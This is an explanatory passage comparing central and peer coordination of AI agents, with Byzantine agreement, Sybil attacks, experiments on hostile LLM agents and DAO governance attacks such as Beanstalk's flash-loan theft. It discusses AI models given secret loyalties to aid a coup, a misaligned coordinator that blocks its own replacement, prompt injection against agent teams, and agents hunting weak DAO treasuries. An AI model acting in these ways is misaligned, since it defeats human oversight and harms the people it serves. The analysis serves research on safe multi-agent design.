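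An economy is harder for a single coordinator to manage because circumstances keep changing, and faster agents would make them change faster. Agents with their own interests also have reasons to mislead the coordinator. A factory that asks a planner for tin gains by exaggerating its needs, while one that buys tin has to pay for every tonne. Prices can also be inaccurate signals of scarcity. If sellers' pricing software keeps the price of tin high, buyers will use less of it even though it is not scarce.

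Hayek's argument counts against a central authority that plans everyone's activities, but much less against one that enforces general rules. A court does not need to know which ships are half empty to punish theft. Bostrom suggests that a superintelligent singleton might likewise enforce a few background conditions and leave the rest to others, staying almost unnoticed in daily life.

### An authority that goes wrong

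A team of agents that depends on a single orchestrator stops working when the orchestrator fails. If the orchestrator is available 99% of the time, the team can be available at most 99% of the time. An equally reliable backup raises that limit to 99.99% if the two fail independently, but two copies of the same model may well fail together.

A coordinator that keeps working but gives bad orders can do more damage than one that shuts down, because an outage is easy to notice. A mistaken coordinator has the right goals but the wrong facts, like the supervisor that relies on an outdated notice. A captured one might serve a company whose agents it regulates. A misaligned AI coordinator pursues a goal that its designers did not intend. Better information would help the mistaken coordinator, but it would only make the other two more effective at doing the wrong thing. New leaders might fix a captured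 institution, but a misaligned AI with enough power could prevent anyone from replacing it.

Bostrom compares the risk of a bad singleton to putting all one's eggs in one basket. When a state goes wrong today, other states may overtake it, intervene, take in its refugees or give its people a model for reform. Under a bad singleton, there would be no independent states to do this. It might also last forever if surveillance allowed it to stop every challenge from within.

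### Using AI to seize power

Tom Davidson, Lukas Finnveden and Rose Hadshar argue in *AI-Enabled Coups* (2025) that advanced AI could let a very small group take control of a state. People who seize power have always needed many others to help them. Soldiers can refuse to fire and officials can refuse to carry out orders, and a coup fails if enough of them do. Once AI systems can do the work of soldiers and officials, a leader needs fewer people to cooperate, and human refusal is no longer much of a check.

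One person or a small group could use advanced AI to seize power in several ways. A head of state could replace soldiers and officials with AI systems that are openly loyal to the leader. Someone inside an AI company could give its models a secret loyalty, which might stay hidden while governments adopted them. Those models could also pass the loyalty on to later models they helped build. A group could also gain a decisive advantage if it alone had access to the most capable systems, which could plan its strategy, develop weapons and carry out cyberattacks.

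A single coordinator directing all of a government's agents would make seizing power easier in some ways, because whoever captured it would control every agent without having to win over each department. Davidson and colleagues recommend rules that forbid AI systems from helping with coups, audits for hidden loyalties, and wider access to powerful systems so that no group has them to itself.

The argument depends on AI systems that can replace soldiers and police as well as office workers, and it is uncertain when such systems will exist. Other groups with similar systems might also resist a coup. But formally dividing power would not be enough to stop one, because ten separate agencies that all used a model secretly loyal to one person would in practice answer to that person.

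### When rivalry is more dangerous

Centralists can reply that several independent powers may be more dangerous than one. Whether they are depends largely on how many of them must fail to cause a global catastrophe. Suppose each power has a 10% chance of going badly wrong, independently of the others. With a single world authority, the chance of catastrophe is 10%. If there are ten powers and all of them must fail to cause a catastrophe, the chance is one in ten billion.

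But if any one of the ten could cause the catastrophe by itself, for example by releasing an engineered virus, the chance that at least one of them goes wrong is:

1 − 0.9^10 ≈ 65%

Dividing power therefore protects people against tyranny, because in this example tyranny requires every power to fail. But it also exposes people to weapons that any one of those powers could use to destroy everyone. Rivalry may also make each power more likely to fail. A state that fears falling behind has a reason to deploy AI systems before testing them properly, and in Fearon's example, a declining state might fight now rather than bargain later from a weaker position.

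Creating a singleton is dangerous because if one state is close to gaining permanent supremacy, its rivals have a strong reason to attack before it succeeds. Bostrom acknowledges that trying to create one by force could be harmful and risky while other powers remain strong. Agreement would be safer, but it might come only after a disaster, just as the League of Nations and the United Nations were founded after world wars.

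A more limited option is a central body that controls only the few technologies that a single power could use to destroy the others. It would still need enough force to inspect and stop any state or company in the world, and it could use that force to take over everything else.

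## Peer-to-peer coordination with hostile members

Agents without a coordinator must make joint decisions by messaging one another. A hostile agent can exploit this by telling different agents different things. Computer scientists call such an agent Byzantine, after the Byzantine generals problem, which Leslie Lamport, Robert Shostak and Marshall Pease published in 1982.

### The Byzantine generals problem

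Several generals have surrounded a city and can communicate only by messenger. One of them, the commander, sends an order to the others, who are lieutenants. Any of them may be a traitor, including the commander. The loyal generals need a procedure that meets two conditions:

- All loyal lieutenants follow the same order.
- If the commander is loyal, they follow the order the commander sent.

If messages are unsigned, the loyal generals can be sure of agreeing on a plan only when the total number of generals, n, is at least 3f + 1, where f is the number of traitors. Tolerating one traitor therefore takes at least four generals, and tolerating two takes at least seven.

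To see why three generals are too few, let A be the commander and B and C the lieutenants.

1. Suppose A is loyal and orders an attack. C is a traitor and tells B that A ordered a retreat. B must attack, because A is loyal.
2. Now suppose A is the traitor, and orders B to attack and C to retreat. C truthfully tells B that A ordered a retreat. B has received the same messages as before, so it attacks again.
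3. C has heard "retreat" from A and "attack" from B. It would have heard the same if A were loyal and B were lying, so C must retreat.

B attacks and C retreats, although both are loyal. More messages don't help, because the traitor can keep making the two situations look alike.

A fourth general, D, solves the problem. Each lieutenant tells the other two what A ordered, then follows the majority of the three reports it has. If A is loyal and C lies, B and D each have two true reports and one false one, so both obey A. Suppose instead that A is the traitor and orders B and D to attack but C to retreat. The lieutenants report their orders honestly, so each has two reports of "attack" and one of "retreat", and all three attack.

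Signatures make lying harder. If nobody can forge A's signature, C cannot invent an order from A. If A signs two conflicting orders, B and C can compare them, recognise A as the traitor and fall back on an agreed default. Three generals are then enough, provided messages arrive within a known time.

If messages can be delayed indefinitely, an agent can't tell a silent hostile agent from an honest one with a slow connection. So the group must be able to decide after hearing from only n − f agents, and f of those may be hostile. Honest replies outnumber hostile ones only if n − 2f is greater than f, so the group again needs at least 3f + 1 agents, even with signatures.

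In many practical systems, a leader proposes a decision, which takes effect if enough of the other agents approve. This leader has much less power than an orchestrator, because the others can reject its proposals and replace it. Agreement still takes a lot of communication. In a group of 100, a single round in which every agent writes to every other takes 9,900 messages.

Agreement does not make a decision correct. If a loyal commander mistakenly orders an attack on a city that has already surrendered, the procedure ensures that every loyal lieutenant attacks. Agents that have all read the same outdated notice can also agree on a false claim without any of them lying.

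### What majority voting adds

Voting can improve a group's answer if its members make different mistakes. Suppose five agents answer a yes-or-no question, and each is right 80% of the time, independently of the others. The majority is right if at least three of them are:

10 × 0.8³ × 0.2² + 5 × 0.8⁴ × 0.2 + 0.8⁵ ≈ 94%

If all five always make the same mistakes, the majority is right only 80% of the time, so the other four votes add nothing. Hostile voters can do more damage than shared mistakes:

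| Five voters | Majority is right |
|---|---|
| Five honest, with independent errors | 94% |
| Five honest, with identical errors | 80% |
| Four honest and independent, one always wrong | 82% |
| Three honest and independent, two always wrong | 51% |

With two hostile voters, the group does much worse than a single honest agent, even though most members are honest. Voting also lowers accuracy when the members are usually wrong. If five independent voters are each right 40% of the time, their majority is right only 32% of the time.

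These figures assume that every agent sees the same votes. If a hostile agent sends "yes" to some agents and "no" to others, honest agents could reach different totals. A group may therefore need an agreement procedure before it can hold a vote.

### How different the models are

Models from different companies may give similar answers, which would limit how much mixing them reduces shared mistakes. In *Artificial Hivemind*, Jiang, Chai and colleagues (2025) gave 25 models 100 open-ended requests, such as writing a motto or a metaphor, and collected 50 answers per request from each model. They measured how similar the answers were using software that represents the meaning of a text as a list of numbers. The average similarity between answers from different models ranged from 71% to 82%. Two of Alibaba's Qwen models wrote an identical motto for a self-help page.

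However, answers to the same request are bound to share a topic and a format. In *How Strong Is the Evidence for the Artificial Hivemind?*, Schaeffer, Miranda and colleagues (2026) looked at pairs of answers that gave different ideas in response to the same request. Between 20% and 32% of these pairs still scored above 0.8, a level the original study treated as a sign of convergence. The original study's pairs passed that level two to three times as often, so some of the effect remains. Neither study collected human answers for comparison.

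Some requests produce very uniform answers. When Schaeffer and colleagues asked 15 models for a metaphor about time, 80.5% of the 750 answers compared it to a river. But a metaphor can't be wrong, so these studies measure similarity, not shared mistakes. Elliot Kim and colleagues measured shared mistakes more directly in *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (2025). On one set of test questions, two models that were both wrong gave the same wrong answer 60% of the time. A group of different models probably falls between the 94% and the 80% in the voting example.

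### False identities

All these limits depend on how many agents are hostile, so they offer little protection if one attacker can pose as many agents. John Douceur named this a Sybil attack in 2002. Under the 3f + 1 rule, 100 honest agents can tolerate up to 49 hostile ones. An attacker with 50 accounts exceeds that limit, and one with 101 wins every majority vote.

Douceur argued that, under realistic conditions, one attacker can always pose as many members unless a trusted authority vouches for identities. An authority could give each person or company one identity, but the group would then depend on a central body that can exclude people or fall under someone's control. Voters would also lose some privacy. One owner may have good reasons to run many agents, so the group would have to count votes by owner rather than by agent.

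Another defence makes influence expensive. In Bitcoin, a participant's influence over the shared ledger depends on how much computing work it does, so extra names bring no advantage. As a result, the network uses about as much electricity as a medium-sized country.

A group could instead require a deposit for each identity. If the deposit is 10 points, an attacker needs 500 points to create 50 identities. The attacker loses its deposits only if somebody can prove that it cheated, and every honest member also has to tie up 10 points. Deposits also favour the rich, as do votes weighted by tokens.

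Even verified identities do not make votes independent if their owners all use the same model.

### When only one agent has what the group needs

A vote can help only if several agents can answer the question. In many networks, a tool or a piece of private data belongs to a single agent, and the others have to find it. *DecArena* (Cheng, Rokhlenko and colleagues, 2026) tested this kind of search in networks of 10 to 1,000 agents. Each agent could see only its own tools and its immediate neighbours, about six on average. To complete a task, the agents had to find up to five specific tools, each with a single owner, and use them in the right order. An agent that received a request could run a tool, refuse, or forward the request to its neighbours.

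Agents running on a Qwen model with no preparation completed 5.2% of the tasks. They completed 53.7% when they exchanged information about nearby tools in advance and remembered which routes had worked. The researchers then made some agents hostile by having them forward requests to the least promising neighbour.

| Hostile agents | Tasks completed |
|---|---|
| 0 | 53.7% |
| 1 | 22.5% |
| 2 | 13.5% |
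| 3 | 3.2% |

Cheng and colleagues do not give the size of the network in this test, so the share of hostile agents is unclear. The result would be much less surprising with three agents in a network of ten than with three in a thousand.

Such networks are fragile. For example, suppose a tenth of the agents are hostile and a task needs five tools, each behind two intermediaries. If each request takes a single route, the chance that all ten intermediaries are honest is only about 35% (0.9^10). Sending each request to every neighbour would create alternative routes but take many more messages.

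The damage was worst when hostile agents were well connected or linked different specialised parts of the network, though the researchers give no separate figures for these cases. In the largest network with such well-connected agents, one agent had 95 neighbours. Nobody had put that agent in charge, but an attacker could gain much more by controlling it than by controlling a typical member.

Honest mistakes also hurt performance. In another test, each agent had two sources of directions, and success fell from 53.7% to 27.2% when one source gave wrong directions.

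### Independent evaluators

When several agents can attempt the same task, the group can compare their answers. Jo (2025), in *Byzantine-Robust Decentralized Coordination of LLM Agents*, proposes a system called DecentLLMs that does this without a leader:

1. Worker agents answer a question independently.
2. Evaluator agents score every answer from 0 to 20 on each of five criteria, such as factual accuracy and logic.
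3. The evaluators exchange their scores, using a protocol that stops a hostile evaluator from sending different scores to different agents.
4. Each evaluator combines the scores for each answer, and the answer with the highest combined score wins.

The system combines scores using the geometric median, which is the point with the smallest total distance to the evaluators' scores. With one criterion, this is the ordinary median. For example, if three honest evaluators score an answer 80, 85 and 90 and two hostile ones score it 0, the average is 51 but the median is 80.

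On 100 exam questions, DecentLLMs chose the right answer 71 times. Simulated leader-based systems chose it 64 times when they required two-thirds of the votes and 50 times when they required a simple majority. The comparison is biased towards DecentLLMs because Jo assumed the leader's answer would rank about a third of the way or halfway down the list and still win approval.

DecentLLMs was faster because it had no leader who could delay a decision. It took about 221 seconds to decide, however many agents were hostile. The leader-based systems took longer with each hostile leader they had to replace, although the simulation assumed the worst case, in which hostile leaders came one after another.

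To test resistance to hostile evaluators, Jo took one question with eight honest evaluators and added hostile ones that gave full marks to a bad answer and none to the others. The system chose a good answer with up to six hostile evaluators but failed with seven, even though honest evaluators were still a majority of the 15. This is probably because the hostile evaluators gave identical scores, which pulled the median in one direction, while the honest evaluators' scores differed and partly cancelled out.

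On the scores reported for this question, a plain average would have resisted five hostile evaluators, only one fewer than the more robust method. The bad answer was also easy to spot, because the researchers had inserted advertisements and changed numbers at random. Even so, the honest evaluators' scores put one incorrect answer above two correct ones. A subtler attack might therefore succeed with fewer hostile evaluators.

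### Learned reputations

An agent can also learn whom to ignore. In the RAPS system, which Li, Zhang and colleagues (2026) present in *Towards Adaptive, Scalable, and Robust Coordination of LLM Agents*, agents announce what they can do, and each message goes to agents whose skills match it. Each agent checks the contributions it receives and keeps its own record of every peer. It estimates the chance that a peer's next contribution will be bad as:

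(bad contributions + 1) / (all contributions + 2)

A new peer's estimated probability of making a bad contribution starts at 1/2. After three bad contributions and one good one, it rises to 4/6, or 67%. The full system gives recent behaviour more weight. It also uses reports from other agents, but discounts them so that false reports cannot easily outweigh an agent's own experience.

Li and colleagues tested RAPS on multiple-choice exam questions with five agents, some instructed to give misleading arguments. They compared it with a version without reputations and with Puppeteer, in which a central controller directs the agents. The table shows the percentage of correct answers.

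| Hostile agents out of five | RAPS | RAPS without reputations | Puppeteer, with an honest controller |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 88.2% | 86.9% | 84.3% |
| 1 | 87.6% | 83.7% | 77.8% |
| 2 | 84.3% | 69.3% | 65.4% |
| 3 | 83.0% | 33.3% | 32.0% |

When Puppeteer's controller was the hostile agent, accuracy fell to 13.7%. An attacker that can choose its target will therefore attack the controller. But with three hostile agents, peers without reputations did hardly better than Puppeteer with an honest controller, so removing the controller was not enough to protect the group.

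RAPS coped with three hostile agents out of five, where the 3f + 1 rule allows only one. This is consistent with the rule, because the rule guarantees protection against every possible lie, while RAPS faced one kind of attack, on questions that the agents could largely check for themselves. An agent that behaved well until an important decision would still have a good reputation when it turned hostile.

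With three hostile members, RAPS did no better than a single honest agent reasoning step by step, which also got 83.0% of the questions right. The advantage of RAPS is that nobody has to know in advance which agents are honest.

### Central and peer teams under attack

The most detailed comparison comes from a simulated game in which four defenders protect an area from two or four intruders for 40 seconds. Ullah, Acharya and Khojasteh (2026), in *Consensus Within, Competition Between*, compared three kinds of team, all running on the same inexpensive Gemini model:

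- In the commander team, one defender's model assigned tasks to everyone.
- In the consensus team, each defender bid for tasks, and an automatic auction settled who took which.
- In the independent team, each defender took the task it had bid most for, without an auction.

When no defender sent false reports, intruders got through in 32% of games against the commander team, 29% against the independent team and 15% against the consensus team. The auction kept defenders from duplicating one another's work. With a perfect network, two or more independent defenders were doing the same task in 68% of checks, but this never happened in the consensus team.

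Some of the commander team's failures had little to do with central control itself. Only 16 of the roughly 39,000 tasks its model assigned were scouting tasks, so nobody saw the intruders for 59% of the time they were active, compared with 41% for the consensus team. A commander that sent out more scouts might have done much better.

The researchers also disrupted the network or had one defender misreport an intruder's position. For the commander team, the table shows the percentage-point change in the share of games in which intruders got through, compared with a perfect network.

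| Problem | Change | 95% confidence interval |
|---|---|---|
| Messages lost in bursts | +10 | −6 to +26 |
| False reports from one defender | +12 | −4 to +27 |
| Short radio range | +18 | +1 to +36 |

The consensus team's rate changed by at most 5 points under any of these conditions. Only the interval for short radio range excludes zero, so the evidence that lost messages and false reports hurt the commander team is weaker. With a short range, only 61% of the commander's orders to change tasks arrived, whereas a defender in the consensus team could still act on its own bids when cut off.

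The hostile defender was never the commander, so the test left out the most dangerous case for a centralised team. The commander still accepted at least one false report in 55 of 60 games.

In games with false reports, intruders got through in only 4 of 60 when a better model, GPT-6.1 Sol, was the commander, compared with 22 of 60 with the cheaper model. The consensus team owed much of its success to ordinary software that tightly limited what the agents could decide. When the cheaper model could change how the auction valued each task, intruders got through in 53% of games instead of 15%.

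Ullah and colleagues cite two experiments that are less favourable to peer coordination. In one, on planning for teams of robots, peers that debated until they agreed did worse than a central planner. In the other, a hierarchy coped best with faulty agents.

Centralised and decentralised teams had closer safety scores in *TAMAS* (Kavathekar, Jain and colleagues, 2025), a benchmark of 300 attacks on teams of four agents. The attacks included malicious instructions in a user's request or in material the agents read, and hostile agents inside the team. Teams built with CrewAI had an average safety score of 37.1 out of 100 with an orchestrator and 36.0 when agents worked in a fixed sequence.

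Although the overall averages are nearly tied, six of the seven models were safer with an orchestrator. Only a small Llama model, which had by far the highest safety scores in both arrangements, did better without one. Excluding that model, the averages are 30.5 with an orchestrator and 26.7 without.

Kavathekar and colleagues found that a team's organisation mattered most when malicious instructions were hidden in material the agents read. In teams built with Microsoft's AutoGen, these attacks succeeded 27% of the time with an orchestrator and 56% when agents took turns in a fixed order. Organisation mattered much less when one agent was deliberately disruptive. Those attacks succeeded about 44% of the time with an orchestrator and 47% without one, whether agents took fixed turns or chose who went next. The models tested are now old, and newer ones may resist these attacks better.

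## Decentralised governance among people: commons and token-voting organisations

The experiments with peer-to-peer agents last minutes or hours, but some human communities have managed shared pastures and canals for centuries without an outside authority. People who argue about decentralised governance for AI cite the record of these communities and that of decentralised autonomous organisations (DAOs), which date from 2016. The members of a DAO control shared money or software by voting, and programs on a blockchain carry out the results.

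### Ostrom's design principles

A fishery is a social dilemma if each fisher gains by catching more but heavy fishing destroys the stock. Elinor Ostrom collected cases in which users had solved such dilemmas themselves. Until the 1980s, many scholars had assumed that users could not do this, and recommended government control or private ownership. One of Ostrom's cases was the Swiss village of Törbel, where a rule from 1517 let villagers send only as many cows to the shared summer pasture as they could feed through the winter. Neighbours could count one another's cows in winter, so the rule was easy to enforce.

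The successful communities had very different rules, so in *Governing the Commons* (1990) Ostrom proposed eight general principles that their rules tended to follow. *A Review of Design Principles for Community-based Natural Resource Management* (Cox, Arnold and Villamayor Tomás, 2010) tested these principles against 91 later studies, which included 77 detailed cases. It split three of the principles in two. A case supported a principle if the community met it and succeeded, or did not meet it and failed.

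| Principle | Cases with evidence | Supporting cases per contrary case |
|---|---|---|
| 1. It is clear who may use the resource | 63 | 5.3 |
| It is clear where the resource begins and ends | 42 | 2.2 |
| 2. Rules for using the resource suit local conditions | 30 | 5.0 |
| Users' benefits are in proportion to what they contribute | 22 | 10.0 |
| 3. Most people affected by the rules can help change them | 49 | 2.8 |
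| 4. Monitors check the resource and its users | 63 | 3.8 |
| The monitors are users or answer to them | 38 | 11.7 |
| 5. Penalties rise with the seriousness of the offence | 36 | 2.3 |
| 6. Users can settle disputes quickly and cheaply | 42 | 3.2 |
| 7. Governments let users make their own rules | 51 | 2.2 |
| 8. Small groups work within larger ones, in several layers | 51 | 2.0 |

Every principle had at least twice as many supporting cases as contrary ones, though the evidence for layers fell just short of statistical significance. The evidence was strongest for monitors who answered to the users. Of the 28 communities that had them, 27 succeeded, compared with 2 of the 10 that did not. The evidence for rising penalties was weaker. Of the 20 communities that used them, 13 succeeded, compared with 4 of the 16 that did not.

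These figures do not prove that the principles cause success. Villagers who already trust one another may find it easier both to appoint monitors and to protect a forest. Some critics that Cox and colleagues cite argue similarly that successful communities can follow the principles because their members are vulnerable to one another.

### Why some commons collapse

Two forests in Nepal show why it matters whom the monitors answer to. Users of the Jylachitti forest hired two guards, paid them from household contributions and supervised their work. In Dhulikhel, the local authorities paid the guards, and the municipality banned all harvesting, even of the leaf litter and fallen twigs that villagers had always collected. Few people complied, and overharvesting soon followed.

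Good rules can fail when communities don't enforce them. Three communities in Maharashtra, India, all had graduated penalties for misusing their forests, but only the one that applied them strictly managed its forest well. Disputes can also become too serious for existing procedures to settle. At Chilika Lake in eastern India, newcomers began competing with traditional fishing communities in the 1990s. The conflict turned violent in 1999 and four people were shot.

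Outside markets can undermine arrangements that worked while a community was isolated. Fishing communities near markets in Papua New Guinea had probably overfished the most valuable species. Cox and colleagues suggest that trade makes people less dependent on the shared resource, so they lose less when it declines.

How easily people can monitor one another also depends on circumstances. Farmers in one Peruvian irrigation system water the fields section by section, so neighbours can see anyone who takes water out of turn. In her Nobel lecture, *Beyond Markets and States* (2009), Ostrom reports that people in laboratory experiments take too much from a shared resource when they are isolated and anonymous. They take less when they can talk to one another, although standard game theory predicts that talking will make no difference.

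Most of this evidence comes from small communities. Cox and colleagues think several of the principles could plausibly apply on a larger scale, but their review did not test this.

### How a DAO makes a decision

DAOs try to govern without a community of this kind. Their members are often strangers who use pseudonyms, and anyone can join by buying tokens, digital units that trade on open markets. Each token usually carries one vote, so a member gains no extra votes by splitting tokens among false identities. Holders can delegate their votes to a representative. Feichtinger, Fritsch and colleagues (2024), in *SoK*, cite an estimate that DAOs hold more than $30 billion.

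At Compound, a lending service governed by holders of the COMP token, a proposal went through the following steps under the rules in force in mid-2024:

1. Someone with at least 25,000 votes submits a proposal in the form of code, for example an instruction to transfer money.
2. Members have two days to review it. The software then records how many votes each account has, and tokens bought later do not count.
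3. Voting lasts three days. The proposal passes if a majority supports it and it receives at least 400,000 votes in favour.
4. The approved proposal waits in a queue for two more days.
5. Anyone can then trigger it, and the software carries out its instructions. No manager has to sign off the payment.

### The price of a majority

Someone who buys enough of a DAO's voting tokens can take control of its treasury. Suppose a DAO has issued 10 million tokens worth $5 each and has a treasury of $50 million, and holders of only 10% of the tokens usually vote. An attacker can buy just over 1 million tokens from people who don't vote, for about $5 million, and outvote all the usual voters. The attacker can then pass a proposal to take the treasury and gain about $45 million, even if the tokens become worthless.

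A real attack would probably cost more, because buying a tenth of all tokens would push up the price and alarmed holders might turn out to vote. An attacker would need just over 5 million tokens to be certain of winning. These would cost about $25 million at the starting price, which is still only half the treasury.

The treasury may also be worth less than it appears, because DAOs often hold large amounts of their own tokens, which would lose value after a theft. Feichtinger and colleagues examined 26 DAOs and found that the treasury was often worth more than all the tokens delegated for voting, but rarely once they left out the DAO's own tokens.

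Borrowing voting tokens is far cheaper than buying them. At an interest rate of 10% a year, borrowing $5 million of tokens for a week costs less than $10,000. The borrower must put up collateral, but gets it back by returning the same number of tokens, whatever they are then worth. Some services rent out votes without the tokens, though Feichtinger and colleagues found that the one they studied, Paladin Lending, had too few tokens for an attacker to rely on it alone.

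An attacker might also bribe delegates, who control other people's votes. Delegates may own few tokens themselves, so they lose little if the price collapses. But most use a public name or a known pseudonym, and could lose their reputation or face prosecution.

The cheapest method is a flash loan, which needs no collateral because the borrower has to repay it within the same transaction. If the borrower does not repay, the software cancels the whole transaction and the lender loses nothing. This works only against a DAO that lets someone acquire votes, cast them and carry out the result in a single transaction.

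### Beanstalk, April 2022

An emergency rule made this possible at Beanstalk, which issued a digital coin intended to stay worth one dollar. The rule allowed a proposal to be executed immediately with two-thirds of the votes once it had been open for 24 hours. Immunefi's *Hack Analysis* identifies this rule as the underlying weakness.

On 17 April 2022, after a proposal had been open for the required day, an attacker did the following in one transaction:

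1. The attacker took out a flash loan of about $1 billion.
2. The attacker used it to acquire about 80% of Beanstalk's votes, according to *Balancing Security and Liquidity* (2025).
3. The attacker approved and executed the proposal, which handed over the money that users had deposited.
4. The attacker repaid the loan and kept the rest.

The developers put the theft at about $77 million in Beanstalk Farms' *Beanstalk Governance Exploit* (2022). Morris's *Hackers stole $182 million in crypto* (2022) reports an outside estimate of $182 million for the total loss. The attacker did not have to break into anything, because the software followed its rules exactly.

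The developers paused Beanstalk and removed automatic voting. They tried to raise $77 million to replace the stolen money but got only about $10 million, according to Web3 Is Going Just Great's *Beanstalk Farms comes back for round two after $182 million exploit*. Beanstalk reopened in August 2022. Members could still vote, but a group of nine people controlled the account that carried out decisions. Beanstalk Farms (2022) described this as a temporary arrangement until it had a secure replacement.

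### Compound, July 2024

The dispute at Compound took place through proposals and votes, without a flash loan or a trick in the code. In May 2024, an investor known as Humpy proposed moving 92,000 COMP, then worth $5.4 million, into an investment product run by a group called the Golden Boys. Protos' *Compound DAO asleep at the wheel as $25M governance 'attack' passes* reports that votes against the proposal outnumbered votes for it by more than seven to one before the vote was cancelled. A second proposal in July lost by 578,660 votes to 118,530.

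The third proposal was for 499,000 COMP, worth about $24 million. Voting ran over a weekend, and the proposal passed on 28 July by 682,191 votes to 633,636, according to The Block's *$24 million Compound Finance proposal passed by whale over DAO objections* (2024). Support had grown by about 564,000 votes since the second attempt, and opposition by about 55,000. ForkLog reports that only 57 accounts voted. Michael Lewellen, a security adviser to Compound, had warned that several accounts buying COMP on the open market appeared to be connected to the proposals.

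People disagreed about whether this was an attack. Lewellen said it could count as one if the group kept trying to take funds against the will of the other delegates. Humpy replied that the arrangement did not allow anyone to steal or divert the money. Another delegate, the trading firm Wintermute, objected that only the Golden Boys could withdraw it, so Compound would have to trust them to give it back.

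The winning votes represented about $33 million of tokens at that week's price, more than the proposal would transfer. But the voters kept their tokens, so winning cost them only what the tokens lost in value, and COMP fell nearly 7% in a day. The new tokens could also have given the group a decisive advantage in later votes, and Bankless warned that the group could then approve almost any proposal it liked.

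Compound's voting rules had not resolved the dispute, so the two sides negotiated a settlement within two days. According to The Block's *Compound reaches truce with crypto whale Humpy after controversial vote* (2024), Humpy's side gave up the transfer in return for a plan to share 30% of Compound's new reserves each year with holders who locked up their tokens.

### Who actually votes

The worked example assumed a turnout of 10%, which is higher than in most DAOs. Madhwal, Lebedev and colleagues (2026), in *Systematizing DAO Governance*, collected data on 54 DAOs in October 2026. In the median DAO, recent votes used 4.3% of all tokens. At that turnout, the attacker in the example would need about 430,000 tokens, or $2.2 million, unless the DAO required more tokens to pass a proposal.

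A few delegates hold most of the delegated votes. In the median DAO, the largest delegate controlled 42% and the top ten controlled 98%. Two delegates were typically enough for a majority. Many DAOs require a minimum number of votes, or quorum, to stop a handful of members from deciding for everyone. Of the 38 DAOs where delegates could reach the quorum, the largest delegate could reach it alone in 24. In another 11 DAOs, all the delegates together could not reach the quorum.

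Madhwal and colleagues caution that these figures do not show that anyone has captured a DAO. Large delegates may disagree with one another, and meeting a quorum does not guarantee winning a vote. One person may also control several of the accounts, which would make power even more concentrated than it looks.

Delegation is supposed to help members who have no time to study every proposal, but it can concentrate voting power further. *Fairness in Token Delegation* (2025) notes that a popular voting website lets users rank delegates by how many votes they already have but offers little help in finding one who shares their views. Voting power can also be concentrated among insiders. *Slaying the Dragon* (2025) cites an analysis of 872 DAOs, which found that project owners, developers and other insiders had enough votes to decide outcomes alone in 7.5% of the DAOs, on average.

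### Defences that bring back a central authority

Compound records each holder's votes two days after a proposal appears. This rule would have stopped the attack on Beanstalk, which relied on a flash loan that lasts for only one transaction, but it does not stop someone who can afford to hold tokens for a week.

A delay between approving a proposal and carrying it out gives members time to notice that it is harmful, but they also need a way to stop it. In November 2023, an attacker bought tokens in Indexed Finance, a DAO that few people still followed, and proposed taking control of its remaining funds. Members narrowly voted the proposal down. Fearing another attempt, they proposed locking the funds permanently.

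A second attacker then bought enough tokens to win, but too late to vote on the members' proposal, which would take effect first. Neither side wanted the money destroyed, so they negotiated, and the attacker withdrew in return for about $10,000. The DAO later gave control of the funds to a small group of former contributors. Feichtinger and colleagues attribute its survival partly to luck.

After its own dispute, Compound gave a group of eight trusted members the power to cancel any proposal before it takes effect, if four of them agree. The group cannot spend the treasury, but it can veto a proposal to replace it, according to a security review quoted in Tally's *Add Proposal Guardian to Governor Bravo* (2024). For that reason, its power was due to expire after six months unless Compound's members renewed it. In February 2026, they approved Compound Foundation's *Extend Proposal Guardian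 Role for the Community Multisig* (2026), which extended the power to February 2030.

The DAO behind ENS, a naming service for blockchain accounts, found that an attack on it could have returned up to three times its cost. The DAO created a council whose only power is to cancel proposals. Whoever took over this council could block every decision, including one to abolish it, so ENS let anyone remove the council's power after two years.

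Emergencies are another reason to give a few people special powers. In September 2021, Compound's members approved an upgrade with a bug that paid out tokens by mistake, and the fix had to go through the same slow voting process. When Aave, another lending service, learned of a security flaw in November 2023, people with emergency powers immediately paused the affected markets. Members then voted on how to reopen them.

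These defences leave DAOs with different amounts of central authority. Beanstalk's nine members controlled how decisions took effect, whereas the councils at Compound and ENS can block a theft but cannot commit one. Even a council with only a veto is a target for capture, because an attacker who controls it can prevent the DAO from defending itself.

### Blockchains that kept working

When DAOs have failed, the blockchains beneath them have kept working. When the attacker emptied Beanstalk, the computers that maintain the Ethereum blockchain all agreed on what had happened. Bitcoin has run since 2009, and no attacker has rewritten its long-settled payments even though it is an extremely valuable target.

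One reason is that the computers in a blockchain network have an easier task than the members of a DAO. The members have to judge whether a proposal is wise, which no formula can settle. The computers check whether the owner of some coins has signed a payment and has enough to cover it, and anyone can verify the result. Even an attacker with most of Bitcoin's computing power could not forge another owner's signature. The attacker could only block payments or reverse recent ones, and would have to outspend the rest of the network to do so.

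Blockchains are less secure when attacking them is cheap. In August 2020, attackers repeatedly rewrote recent payments on Ethereum Classic, which had far less computing power behind it than Bitcoin. Blockchains also sometimes need people to step in. In March 2013, a software fault split Bitcoin into two conflicting versions for several hours, until developers persuaded the operators of large computing pools to return to the older software.

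Ethereum Classic originated in a dispute over a theft in 2016, when a hacker took about $50 million from an early organisation called The DAO. Most of the Ethereum community switched to a new version of the ledger that reversed the theft, while a minority kept the original, which became Ethereum Classic. The original ledger was accurate, but people had to decide whether the hacker should keep the money.

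### What carries over to AI agents

Ostrom's principles rely on people who know one another and expect to stay. An AI agent's owner can escape a bad reputation by giving the agent a new identity, which a herder in Törbel could not do. Most agents also don't depend on a shared resource to survive, and their owners can move them to another market when one declines. In this respect, agents resemble the fishing communities near markets more than the isolated villages where commons have lasted.

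Monitoring could be easier for agents than for people, because software can record everything an agent does. But the best-supported principle concerns whom the monitors answer to. In the Cournot market, the designers of the experiment wrote the rules and ran the monitoring programs, and the firms had no say in either. A commons on Ostrom's model would let the firms, or the people they act for, change the rules and replace the monitor. Customers would need a say too, or firms that wanted to collude could choose a monitor that allowed it. Letting participants revise the rules has some support from the groups of agents that adapted their own rules after contributions began to lose value.

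Low turnout among human voters need not carry over to AI delegates, because they could read every proposal. *QOC DAO* (2025) sets out a step-by-step design for a DAO run by AI, but a design doesn't show how such delegates would vote. If delegates increased turnout in the worked example from 10% to 40%, an attacker would need 4 million tokens instead of 1 million, raising the cost from about $5 million to $20 million.

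However, if thousands of AI delegates ran on the same model, one misleading proposal could persuade all of them. The records would list them as separate voters, so the concentration of voting power would be harder to see than it is among today's human delegates.

AI could also help attackers. An agent could search continually for DAOs whose treasuries are worth more than the votes needed to take them, and act when members are least likely to notice. Delays of a few days give people time to review a proposal. Agents might check one in minutes, but somebody would still need the power to cancel it.

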